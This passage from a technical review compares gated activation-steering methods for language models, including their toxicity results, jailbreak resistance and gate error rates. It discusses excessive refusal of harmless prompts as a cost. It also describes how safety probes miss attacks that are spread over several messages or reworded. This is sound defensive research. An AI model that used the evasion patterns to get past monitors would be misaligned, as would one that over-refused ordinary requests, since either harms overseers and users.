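| Classifier direction + DSAS | 11.8 | 3.2 | 13.8 |
| LinEAS | 9.8 | 6.5 | 15.6 |
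| LinEAS + DSAS | 4.0 | 2.3 | 12.8 |
| LinEAS + DSAS, joint training, ReLU | 5.2 | 1.6 | 12.9 |
| LinEAS + DSAS, joint training, S-shaped gate | 6.1 | 0.9 | 14.8 |

Adding DSAS to a steering rule lowered toxicity in all nine comparisons with the same rule ungated. The ungated version could also use its best strength within the limits, a comparison missing from the work on GCAV. The full trade-off curves for toxicity against perplexity and MMLU also favour DSAS. Joint training helped only in Gemma, and in Qwen 2.5 7B the jointly trained S-shaped gate's trade-off curve was no better than that of ungated LinEAS.

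DSAS's advantage over the other gated methods depends on which steering rule it scales. In Qwen 2.5 7B, DSAS did better than CAST only when it scaled the difference of means.

Gated steering did worse than ungated steering on Gemma 2. CAST left toxicity at 14.1 per cent, while all three ungated methods cut it to 7 per cent or less within the same limits. CAST hardly changed perplexity or MMLU accuracy, which suggests that it rarely steered, and increasing the steering strength has no effect when the gate doesn't trigger. The best detector setting had an F1 score of 73 per cent. A detector that triggered on every example would score 67 per cent if half of them were toxic. Still, an F1 score of 73 per cent means the detector caught at least 57 per cent of the toxic examples used to set it, so if it rarely triggered in the test, it probably did worse on prompts from the new collection.

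### Does the gate find the toxic words?

A gate can reduce toxicity by opening throughout a toxic passage, without picking out the offensive words. To test whether the text gate responds more strongly to those words, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues ran it on 2,000 online comments in which people had marked the toxic words. They averaged the gate's value over all layers and compared marked tokens with unmarked ones in the same toxic comment. The marked token had the higher value in 70 to 76 per cent of comparisons, depending on the model, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance.

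That is a respectable result for a gate trained on 64 labelled sentences and no labelled words, but the gate puts about a quarter or more of the pairs in the wrong order. One likely reason is that a token's activation also carries information from earlier tokens, so harmless words after an insult can look toxic.

A token-level gate may also turn steering on too late. Cheng et al. (2025) argue in *Steering When Necessary* that the model has often already gone wrong by the time a detector flags unwanted text. Their method therefore corrects tokens the model has already written. It did better than the methods they compared it with on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers, and on six multiple-choice datasets.

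### Blurring only the banana

In an image model, DSAS computes the gate at each position in the activation grid, so in principle it can steer one part of the picture. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues tested this with DMD2, which generates an image from a prompt in a single step. They tried to blur images of six things, including bananas, castles and elephants, and leave other images sharp. For each thing, they used 32 prompts about it, a version of each prompt that asked for a blurred image, and 32 unrelated prompts as controls. They steered with the difference of means and skipped layers where the classifier was less than 75 per cent accurate.

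On new prompts, ungated steering blurred related and unrelated images about equally. With DSAS, the related images became much more blurred as the strength rose, while the unrelated ones stayed closer to the originals. The gate therefore distinguished images that contained the concept from those that did not.

The gate couldn't isolate the object within the image. In a picture with a banana, the gate values were highest over the fruit but also well above normal elsewhere, so the background was blurred too. The training probably contributed, because the classifier learned from activations averaged over the whole grid, which can include typical surroundings such as plates and tables, and the target prompts asked for the entire picture to be blurred.

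### Steering individual neurons

DSAS can steer each token by a different amount, but it still applies the vector to every neuron, meaning every number in the activation. Fereidouni and colleagues argue that this changes many neurons unnecessarily, because some carry no information about the concept and others already have a value typical of the desired text. Their method, GAPS (Gated Activation steering via Posterior and Separability), adds two gates for each neuron.

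The first is fixed before the model runs. For neuron d, let A be the probability that a random source example has a higher value than a random target example. An uninformative neuron has an A of 0.5. GAPS keeps the neuron only if

|A − 0.5| > 7 × √((N₁ + N₂ + 1) / (12 × N₁ × N₂))

where N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of source and target examples. The square root is the standard deviation that A would have by chance. With 700 examples in each set, a neuron needs an A below 0.39 or above 0.61. With 32 in each set, as in the DSAS experiments, the required distance would be 0.51, which is impossible, so GAPS would steer nothing. It needs more data than DSAS, or a lower threshold.

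The second gate checks the neuron's current value, x, at every token. GAPS assumes that the values in each set follow a normal distribution, and estimates how likely x is to come from the source set:

p = f₁(x) / (f₁(x) + f₂(x))

Here f₁ and f₂ are the normal densities for the source and target sets. The gate is 1 if p is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise. For a neuron that passes both gates, the new value is

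x′ = x + g(h) × strength × v_d

where g(h) is the token's gate, from DSAS or CAST, and v_d is the neuron's entry in the steering vector. If the neuron fails either gate, x stays the same.

Suppose a neuron has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2 in toxic text, and a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in clean text. Its A is about 0.81, so it passes the first gate. The entry v_d is 0 − 2 = −2. With a strength of 1 and a token gate of 0.8, the push is 1 × 0.8 × (−2) = −1.6.

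| Current value | Toxic density | Clean density | p | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.199 | 0.054 | 0.79 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.151 | 0.352 | 0.30 | 0.5 |
| −3 | 0.009 | 0.004 | 0.66 | −4.6 |

The gate works as intended in the first two rows but not in the third. There, the value of −3 is already beyond the clean average, but it fits toxic text better because toxic values are more spread out. The gate therefore opens, and steering pushes the neuron even further from both averages. This can't happen when the two standard deviations are equal.

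The formula for p also assumes that toxic and clean text are equally common. If only one token in ten were toxic, p for a value of 2 would fall from 0.79 to 0.29, and the gate would stay closed. Fereidouni and colleagues suggest adjusting this assumption to match the expected use but leave a systematic test to later work.

### How much the neuron gates add

Fereidouni and colleagues tested GAPS on Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 1.7B, steering one layer. They computed the vectors and gates from 5,000 toxic and 5,000 clean examples, then measured toxicity on ten continuations of each of 500 other toxic prompts. As in the DSAS comparison, they limited side effects to 5 per cent for perplexity and 3 per cent for MMLU, but they measured the probability of the correct MMLU answer instead of accuracy. The table gives the percentage of toxic continuations. The range gate, a simpler alternative, steers a neuron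 whenever its value lies within 2.5 standard deviations of the source average.

| Neuron gates | Gemma, CAST | Gemma, DSAS | Qwen, CAST | Qwen, DSAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.70 | 3.52 | 3.56 | 4.06 |
| Fixed gate only | 2.78 | 2.06 | 3.20 | 3.18 |
| Range gate only | 4.52 | 3.80 | 2.52 | 2.60 |
| Current-value gate only | 3.06 | 1.26 | 2.16 | 1.86 |
| Both GAPS gates | 2.14 | 0.48 | 2.12 | 2.32 |

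The best result was in Gemma, where unsteered toxicity was 6.52 per cent. DSAS alone reduced it to 3.52 per cent, and DSAS with GAPS reduced it to 0.48 per cent, or 24 of the 5,000 continuations. The gate for current values produced most of the improvement. It also did better than the range gate in every case, which supports comparing both distributions instead of checking only whether a value is normal for toxic text. But in Qwen with DSAS, adding the fixed gate made the result slightly worse.

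Fereidouni and colleagues chose the fixed gate's multiplier of 7 using the same Gemma test that produced the 0.48 per cent result. This hardly matters, because the other multipliers they tried, from 5 to 9, gave between 0.40 and 0.70 per cent. It matters more that perplexity at 0.48 per cent was 16.5, compared with 16.1 for the unsteered model. The current-value gate alone reached 1.26 per cent with a perplexity of 15.3, so part of the final reduction came from accepting more side effects, within the permitted limit.

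The gains were smaller when the task was to stop the model from mentioning one of seven concepts, such as "baby" or "football". In Gemma, DSAS reduced mentions to 68 per cent of their original level, and adding GAPS reduced them further, to 53 per cent. In Qwen, the figures were 66 and 59 per cent.

### Conflicting rankings

The ranking of the methods depends on the task and on who runs the test. Sheng and colleagues compared AlphaSteer with CAST on seven types of jailbreak, using 100 harmful questions, and on the mathematics tests MATH and GSM8K. All figures are percentages, and higher is better.

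| Model | Method | Jailbreaks resisted | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Unsteered | 48.0 | 45 | 81 |
| | Refusal vector always on | 100.0 | 37 | 65 |
| | CAST | 80.6 | 0 | 0 |
| | AlphaSteer | 91.9 | 46 | 84 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Unsteered | 20.6 | 67 | 96 |
| | Refusal vector always on | 100.0 | 2 | 1 |
| | CAST | 67.3 | 0 | 0 |
| | AlphaSteer | 97.3 | 65 | 95 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Unsteered | 24.7 | 44 | 79 |
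| | Refusal vector always on | 99.4 | 0 | 0 |
| | CAST | 73.0 | 0 | 0 |
| | AlphaSteer | 98.2 | 43 | 79 |

AlphaSteer protects the model almost as well as a constant refusal vector does, and it barely changes mathematics scores. Sheng and colleagues think CAST scored zero because its detector mistook mathematics problems for harmful prompts. That can't be the whole explanation in Llama, because adding AlphaSteer's refusal vector to every prompt still left scores of 37 and 65. CAST's vector or steering strength must have been more damaging.

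In Qwen 2.5 7B, AlphaSteer was far better than CAST against jailbreaks, but CAST was better in the toxicity comparison by Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues. AlphaSteer was designed for refusal, and it learns from harmless examples which directions to leave unchanged. Thirty-two examples span at most 32 of a layer's many dimensions, so AlphaSteer can learn little about the rest from them. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues instead attribute its weaker toxicity result to overfitting in a matrix with far more parameters than their own gate. That seems doubtful because, apart from r, the fitted matrix depends on only one learned vector, u.

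Fereidouni and colleagues designed neither CAST nor DSAS, which makes their results useful here. Without the neuron gates, the two methods performed about equally, with toxicity slightly lower under DSAS in Gemma and under CAST in Qwen. The larger training sets may have helped CAST. Fereidouni and colleagues also describe CAST as checking the current activation at each generation step, which the original method doesn't do.

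All these comparisons used open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, and most measured toxicity. In each one, the researchers proposing a new method also set up the competing methods, and their own method performed best. Sheng and colleagues acknowledge they don't know whether AlphaSteer works on larger models or on models trained for long reasoning.

*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) tests another behaviour, getting a model to answer "unknown" when it would otherwise guess wrongly. On 4,000 factual questions, it compared steering gated by a probe with ungated difference-of-means steering, at strengths that did equal harm on a reference group of questions. On errors where the model was uncertain, gated steering increased abstention by 29 percentage points in Llama, compared with 25 for ungated steering. The increases were 25 and 12 points in Qwen, and 17 and 15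 in Gemma.

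## How often does the gate err, and what do its errors cost?

A gate's miss rate is the share of inputs needing steering on which it stays off, and its false-alarm rate is the share of all other inputs on which it turns on. Neither rate depends on how common the inputs needing steering are, but the number of errors does. A gate that looks accurate on equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts can therefore be wrong most of the times it turns on in ordinary use, if harmful prompts are rare there.

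### When harmful prompts are rare

With CAST, Hermes 2 Pro refused 83.3 per cent of harmful prompts and 2.4 per cent of harmless ones. If 100 of 10,000 prompts were harmful, the model would refuse about 83 of them and 238 harmless ones at these rates, so only about a quarter of its refusals would be correct.

Steering does not account for all of these refusals. Without it, Hermes 2 Pro already refused 19.3 per cent of harmful prompts and 1.0 per cent of harmless ones, which would be 19 and 99 prompts here. Steering therefore adds 64 correct refusals and 139 wrong ones. The balance changes with the share of harmful prompts:

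| Harmful prompts | Correct refusals added | Wrong refusals added | Share of all refusals that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3,200 | 70 | 97% |
| 10% | 640 | 126 | 79% |
| 1% | 64 | 139 | 26% |
| 0.1% | 6 | 140 | 3% |

Steering adds more wrong refusals than correct ones when fewer than about 2.1 per cent of prompts are harmful. That may still be acceptable if a harmful answer could lead to serious injury, but probably not if the answer would only be rude.

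These figures are rough, because the rate of 2.4 per cent comes from 12 refusals among 500 harmless prompts. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 1.4 to 4.1 per cent, so the model might refuse from about 140 to 410 of the 9,900 harmless prompts. Measuring a low false-alarm rate precisely takes thousands of harmless examples.

### Choosing the threshold

Lee and colleagues set CAST's threshold by F1, a score that combines correct triggers, misses and false alarms, on equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts. By the earlier estimate, the switch in Hermes 2 Pro turns on for about 81 per cent of harmful prompts and 1.5 per cent of harmless ones. Its F1 score is 0.89 if half the prompts are harmful, but 0.49 if only 1 per cent are, because false alarms then outnumber correct triggers. A threshold that maximises F1 on balanced data may therefore be far from the best for ordinary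 use. F1 also treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, which designers rarely want.

A more direct approach is to estimate how common the condition is, decide what each error costs, and minimise

number of misses × cost of a miss + number of false alarms × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a detector's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and average 0 for harmless prompts and 3 for harmful ones. A threshold of 1.5 gives the fewest errors when half the prompts are harmful. The table shows the results at three thresholds when 100 of 10,000 prompts are harmful, with the damage from errors expressed as an equivalent number of false alarms.

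| Threshold | Misses | False alarms | Cost if errors count equally | Cost if a miss counts as 10 false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.50 | 6.7 | 661 | 668 | 728 |
| 2.26 | 23.0 | 118 | 141 | 348 |
| 3.03 | 51.2 | 12 | 63 | 524 |

If the errors count equally, the best threshold is about 3.03, even though the detector then misses half the harmful prompts. If a miss counts ten times as much as a false alarm, the best threshold is about 2.26. The threshold chosen on balanced data is the worst of the three in both cases.

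Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe how they made this choice for a real product. They trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, to detect prompts asking for help with cyberattacks. The probes monitor prompts and do no steering, but they face the same detection problem as a gate. On the two sets of prompts used for tuning, the chosen threshold minimises

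50 × false-alarm rate on ordinary prompts + 5 × miss rate on attacks

These weights count the false-alarm rate ten times as heavily as the miss rate, but attacks are very rare, so a single miss can still count for far more than a single false alarm. If one prompt in 10,000 were an attack, there would be 9,999 harmless prompts that could trigger a false alarm for every attack that could be missed. The weights would then imply that one missed attack is about as bad as 1,000 false alarms.

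Kramár and colleagues also report results with the weight on misses cut from 5 to 1. For the probe they selected for further experiments, false alarms on ordinary short prompts fell from 0.7 to 0.2 per cent, and those on harmless questions about cybersecurity fell from 6.7 to 2.0 per cent. But the probe missed 16.7 per cent of short attacks, up from 8.6 per cent, and 39 per cent of attacks spread over several messages, up from 26 per cent. Part of the change may come from using a different probe, because they use the same weighted measure to pick the best of 100 training runs.

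### Calibration

A soft gate has no threshold to adjust, so its behaviour depends directly on the classifier's probabilities. A classifier is calibrated if those probabilities match how often the concept is present, so that 90 per cent of the inputs given a probability of 0.9 show the concept.

Like the neuron gate in GAPS, a classifier trained on equal numbers of positive and negative examples assumes that half of all inputs are positive. If the true share is π, the corrected logit is

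new logit = old logit + ln(π / (1 − π))

When 1 per cent of inputs are positive, the correction is −4.6. An input with a probability of 0.99 has a logit of 4.6, so its corrected logit is 0 and its corrected probability is 0.5. Without the correction, a soft gate such as DSAS would apply 99 per cent of its full push to an input that is as likely to be harmless as harmful.

With a hard gate, the correction has the same effect as raising the threshold. With a soft gate, it weakens the push on every input, including those that need it, so a designer who considers misses worse than false positives may prefer a smaller correction.

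The correction assumes that harmful and harmless inputs each look the same in use as in training, and that only their proportions have changed. It also can't fix the overly large logits that result when a classifier separates a small training set perfectly. Checking calibration requires labelled inputs from actual use, grouped by predicted probability. This takes a lot of labelling when the condition is rare, because at a rate of 1 per cent, 10,000 inputs contain only about 100 positives.

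### Errors that build up over a reply

A gate that checks every token has many more chances to make a mistake. If it raises a false alarm on 0.1 per cent of harmless tokens and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one in a reply of 500 tokens is

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 39%

The chance of at least one false alarm in 5,000 tokens is over 99 per cent. To keep that chance at 1 per cent over 500 tokens, the gate's false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.002 per cent per token.

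Errors on neighbouring tokens are unlikely to be independent, because those tokens share most of their context. If false alarms always came in runs of ten, the same rate of 0.1 per cent would affect only about 5 per cent of replies, but each affected reply would contain ten or more wrongly steered tokens. A designer therefore can't calculate how many replies contain an error from the rate per token alone, and needs to measure it on whole replies.

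The harm from a false alarm also depends on how long the gate stays on. Some gates stay on for the rest of the reply, while others reset at every token. The table compares the two types on 500 harmless tokens, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent per token, and on a harmful passage of 50 tokens, where the detector has only a 10 per cent chance of recognising each token. The comparison assumes that errors on different tokens are independent.

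| | Switch stays on | Switch resets |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless tokens steered, out of 500 | 107 | 0.5 |
| Harmful tokens steered, out of 50 | 41 | 5 |

A gate that stays on once triggered makes a weak detector much more useful, because the detector only has to detect the passage once. But a single false alarm then causes a long stretch of unnecessary steering. A gate that resets is better when the detector can detect most of the relevant tokens and the rest of the reply matters.

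Resetting may not undo the effect of a mistake. If a false alarm makes a model begin its reply with an apology, the model may go on to refuse without any further steering. Because CAST checks only the prompt, a longer reply doesn't raise its false-alarm rate.

A compromise is to require evidence from several tokens. If errors were independent, requiring two triggers in a row would cut the chance of a false alarm in 500 tokens from 39 per cent to about 0.05 per cent. The real improvement would be smaller, because false triggers are likely to occur on neighbouring tokens.

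### Long prompts

Kramár and colleagues found this trade-off in real prompts. A probe scores every token, and the method has to combine the scores into one decision. They trained most of their probes only on short prompts and conversations, then tested them on prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens, most of it computer code. In the harmful versions, a request for help with an attack appeared at the start, at the end or just before the last block of code.

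The table gives error rates in per cent. The last row is a language model with a written instruction to classify the prompt.

| Detector | False alarms, short | False alarms, long | Misses, short | Misses, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 1.05 | 0.5 | 13.7 | 99.1 |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.01 | 13.6 | 11.4 | 1.7 |
| Attention probe | 0.3 | 0.0 | 10.0 | 87.9 |
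| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 0.6 | 1.2 | 9.4 | 1.3 |
| Highest-scoring tokens, 20 scores per token | 1.1 | 82.1 | 9.5 | 0.0 |
| Attention over windows of ten tokens | 0.7 | 1.2 | 8.6 | 3.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3 | 0.7 | 8.6 | 6.1 |

The linear probe that averages over all tokens is similar to the detectors in many steering methods. It did reasonably well on short prompts but missed almost every attack in long ones. Suppose each harmful token scores 10 and every other token scores −1. A 100-token harmful request then gives an average of 0.1 in a 1,000-token prompt, just above zero, but nearly −1 in a 900,000-token prompt.

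Using the highest scores avoids this dilution, but one unusual harmless token can then cause a false alarm, and a long prompt has more tokens that could do so. The version in the table raised false alarms on 82 per cent of ordinary long prompts. The highest moving average was less extreme, but it still raised false alarms on 75 per cent of harmless conversations about cybersecurity.

The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected takes an attention-weighted average within each window of ten tokens, then uses the highest result. Averaging removes isolated errors, but a harmful passage can still score highly because it can fill a whole window. The probe's error rates were close to those of the attention probe trained on long prompts, which cost 22 times as much to train as one trained on short prompts. A gate for long documents therefore needs either long training examples or a way to combine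 scores that does not depend on text length.

### Other changes in the input

The selected probe also missed 26 per cent of attacks that became clear only over several messages, although its training data included such conversations, and 42 per cent of harmful requests that a language model had rewritten to make their purpose less obvious. Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a classifier, missed 14 and 21 per cent respectively. No detector was best on every kind of input, and Kramár and colleagues say that their methods don't greatly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

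A single accuracy figure from one test set is thus a poor guide to how a gate will perform in use. These results come only from cybersecurity, which is a hard subject because legitimate questions about defending a system resemble requests to attack it. But the probes had some advantages over the gates in earlier sections, since specialists labelled many of the examples and most of the probes were more complex than a linear classifier.

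### What unnecessary steering does to an answer

The expected damage to harmless inputs is the false-alarm rate multiplied by the damage steering does in each false alarm. Halving either one halves the expected damage, so weaker steering can make up for a less accurate gate.

Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, studied one way in which steering damages answers. They steer a model's attention, which compares a list of numbers for the current token, the query, with one for each earlier token, the key. Adding strength × r to the query changes the score of a token with key k by

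strength × (r · k) / √d

where d is the number of entries in the query. If every score changes by the same amount, attention stays the same. If the changes differ, attention moves from some tokens to others.

Suppose a question contains one important token with an attention score of 3 and ten unimportant ones with a score of 0. The important token gets e³ / (e³ + 10), or 67 per cent of the attention. If steering raises the score of each unimportant token by 1, this falls to 42 per cent, and the model gets less of the information needed to answer the question.

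Luo and colleagues found that in ordinary reasoning and instruction tasks with about 250 tokens, fewer than 30 tokens received 80 per cent of the attention. Steering often moved attention away from those tokens, and more so at higher strengths. Blocking every change in attention preserved the model's abilities but removed most of the steering effect.

They therefore remove only the parts of the vector that tend to move attention from important tokens to unimportant ones, and only in the parts of the network where this happens most. They report that this reduced the loss of ability by a factor of five to seven while keeping more than 95 per cent of the steering effect. False alarms would then do less harm, even with the same detector. However, most methods in this report add a vector to a layer's whole activation, which changes the keys and other quantities as well as the queries, so this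 fix may not work as well for them.

### An independent test of side effects

In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) tested a gate that others had proposed. They steered Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B with five methods, aiming to stop refusals, reduce hallucination and reduce bias. They used 18 datasets to measure these and other qualities, including social behaviour and reasoning. They did not test steering towards refusal, which was CAST's original purpose.

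Effectiveness is the share of the gap between the unsteered score and a perfect score that steering closes. Raising a score from 60 to 70 per cent, for example, closes a quarter of the gap. The measure of side effects, which they call entanglement, is

square root of the average squared change in the other scores

If three other scores change by 0, 0 and 30 percentage points, the result is about 17 points. If each changes by 10, the result is 10 points, so one large change counts more than several small ones with the same total. Improvements count the same as losses, so a high value means that steering changed the model in unintended ways, but not necessarily for the worse.

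Siu and colleagues compared three versions of steering. The standard version rejects any combination of layer and strength that changes the next-token probabilities too much on ordinary instructions. The unfiltered version drops this check and keeps the most effective combination. The gated version also drops the check but applies the steering only when a CAST-style detector finds the condition.

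Results varied with the goal:

- **Refusal:** the gated version was as effective as the unfiltered one, with side effects close to those of the standard version.
- **Hallucination:** the gated version was usually the most effective, with only slightly more side effects.
- **Bias:** the gated version did worse, because the gate turned on too often. The questions about bias resembled the ordinary instructions used to set it.

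The unfiltered version often had more than twice the side effects of the standard one, so a gate can prevent much of the damage from strong steering. No version combined the gate with the filter, so the comparison does not show whether a gate improves steering that has already passed the filter.

Some serious side effects remained even with the gate. Gated steering to make Llama contradict a given text less often also made it less able to refuse harmful requests, more likely to agree with toxic statements and less accurate on moral questions. In Qwen, gated steering that reduced one form of bias could increase another. A false alarm can therefore make a model less safe as well as less helpful. A correct trigger can do the same, because the gate controls only when steering is applied.

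These results may understate what a well-trained gate can do. Siu and colleagues used one of the candidate steering vectors as the condition vector, whereas CAST trains a separate one from examples of the condition. They generated only 64 tokens per answer and allowed no reasoning beforehand, so the test provides little evidence about errors that build up over a long reply.

### Blocking, rerouting or adding an instruction

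Once a detector has flagged an input, the system can steer the model, print a fixed refusal, send the input to another model or a person, or add an instruction to the prompt. The detector's errors affect all of these responses, but the consequences depend on which response is used.

Blocking guarantees a refusal whenever the detector triggers. After a false alarm, the user gets no answer, but the error is visible, so the user can rephrase the question and the operator can count the complaints. A steered answer can be worse without anyone noticing, for example if steering reduces the model's attention to an important number in a mathematics problem.

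**Rerouting** lets a system run a detector that uses little compute first, and a more demanding one only on the prompts the first flags. In the Hermes 2 Pro example, the switch would flag about 81 harmful prompts and 150 harmless ones. If a second check were right 90 per cent of the time and its errors were unrelated to those of the first, 73 harmful prompts and 15 harmless ones would remain flagged. The share of flagged prompts that were harmful would rise from about 35 to 83 per cent, and only 2 per cent of the traffic would need the second check.

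Kramár and colleagues tested a version that can also correct misses. They accept the probe's decision when its score is very low or very high, and send the prompts in between to a language model. When they sent about 8 per cent of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the weighted error was lower than with either detector alone. A combination that used Flash less often still had a lower error than Flash alone, at roughly one-fiftieth of the cost. The confidence intervals overlap, and they identified the best operating points from the test results, so the gain in accuracy is uncertain, but the saving in cost is much clearer.

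**Adding an instruction** is attractive because prompting controlled text better than ungated vectors did in AxBench. Lee and colleagues found that CAST usually confined a model to one subject better than a prompt did, but their prompt had to make the model both recognise the subject and refuse everything else. If a detector recognised the subject, the instruction would only need to produce the refusal, and their result doesn't show that steering is better at producing refusals. However, other text in the prompt may contradict the instruction, and it is awkward to insert halfway through a reply.

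**Steering** suits flagged inputs that still need a normal answer. It can begin in the middle of a reply, needs no second model, and can vary in strength, so a soft gate can steer a doubtful input weakly instead of blocking it outright. This is an advantage only if weak steering does little harm when it is applied wrongly. Results from Braun and colleagues offer some support, since the quality of their steered summaries dropped substantially only beyond a strength of about 2. A system could therefore steer weakly when the detector's result is uncertain, and block the input or send it for review when the probability of serious harm is high.
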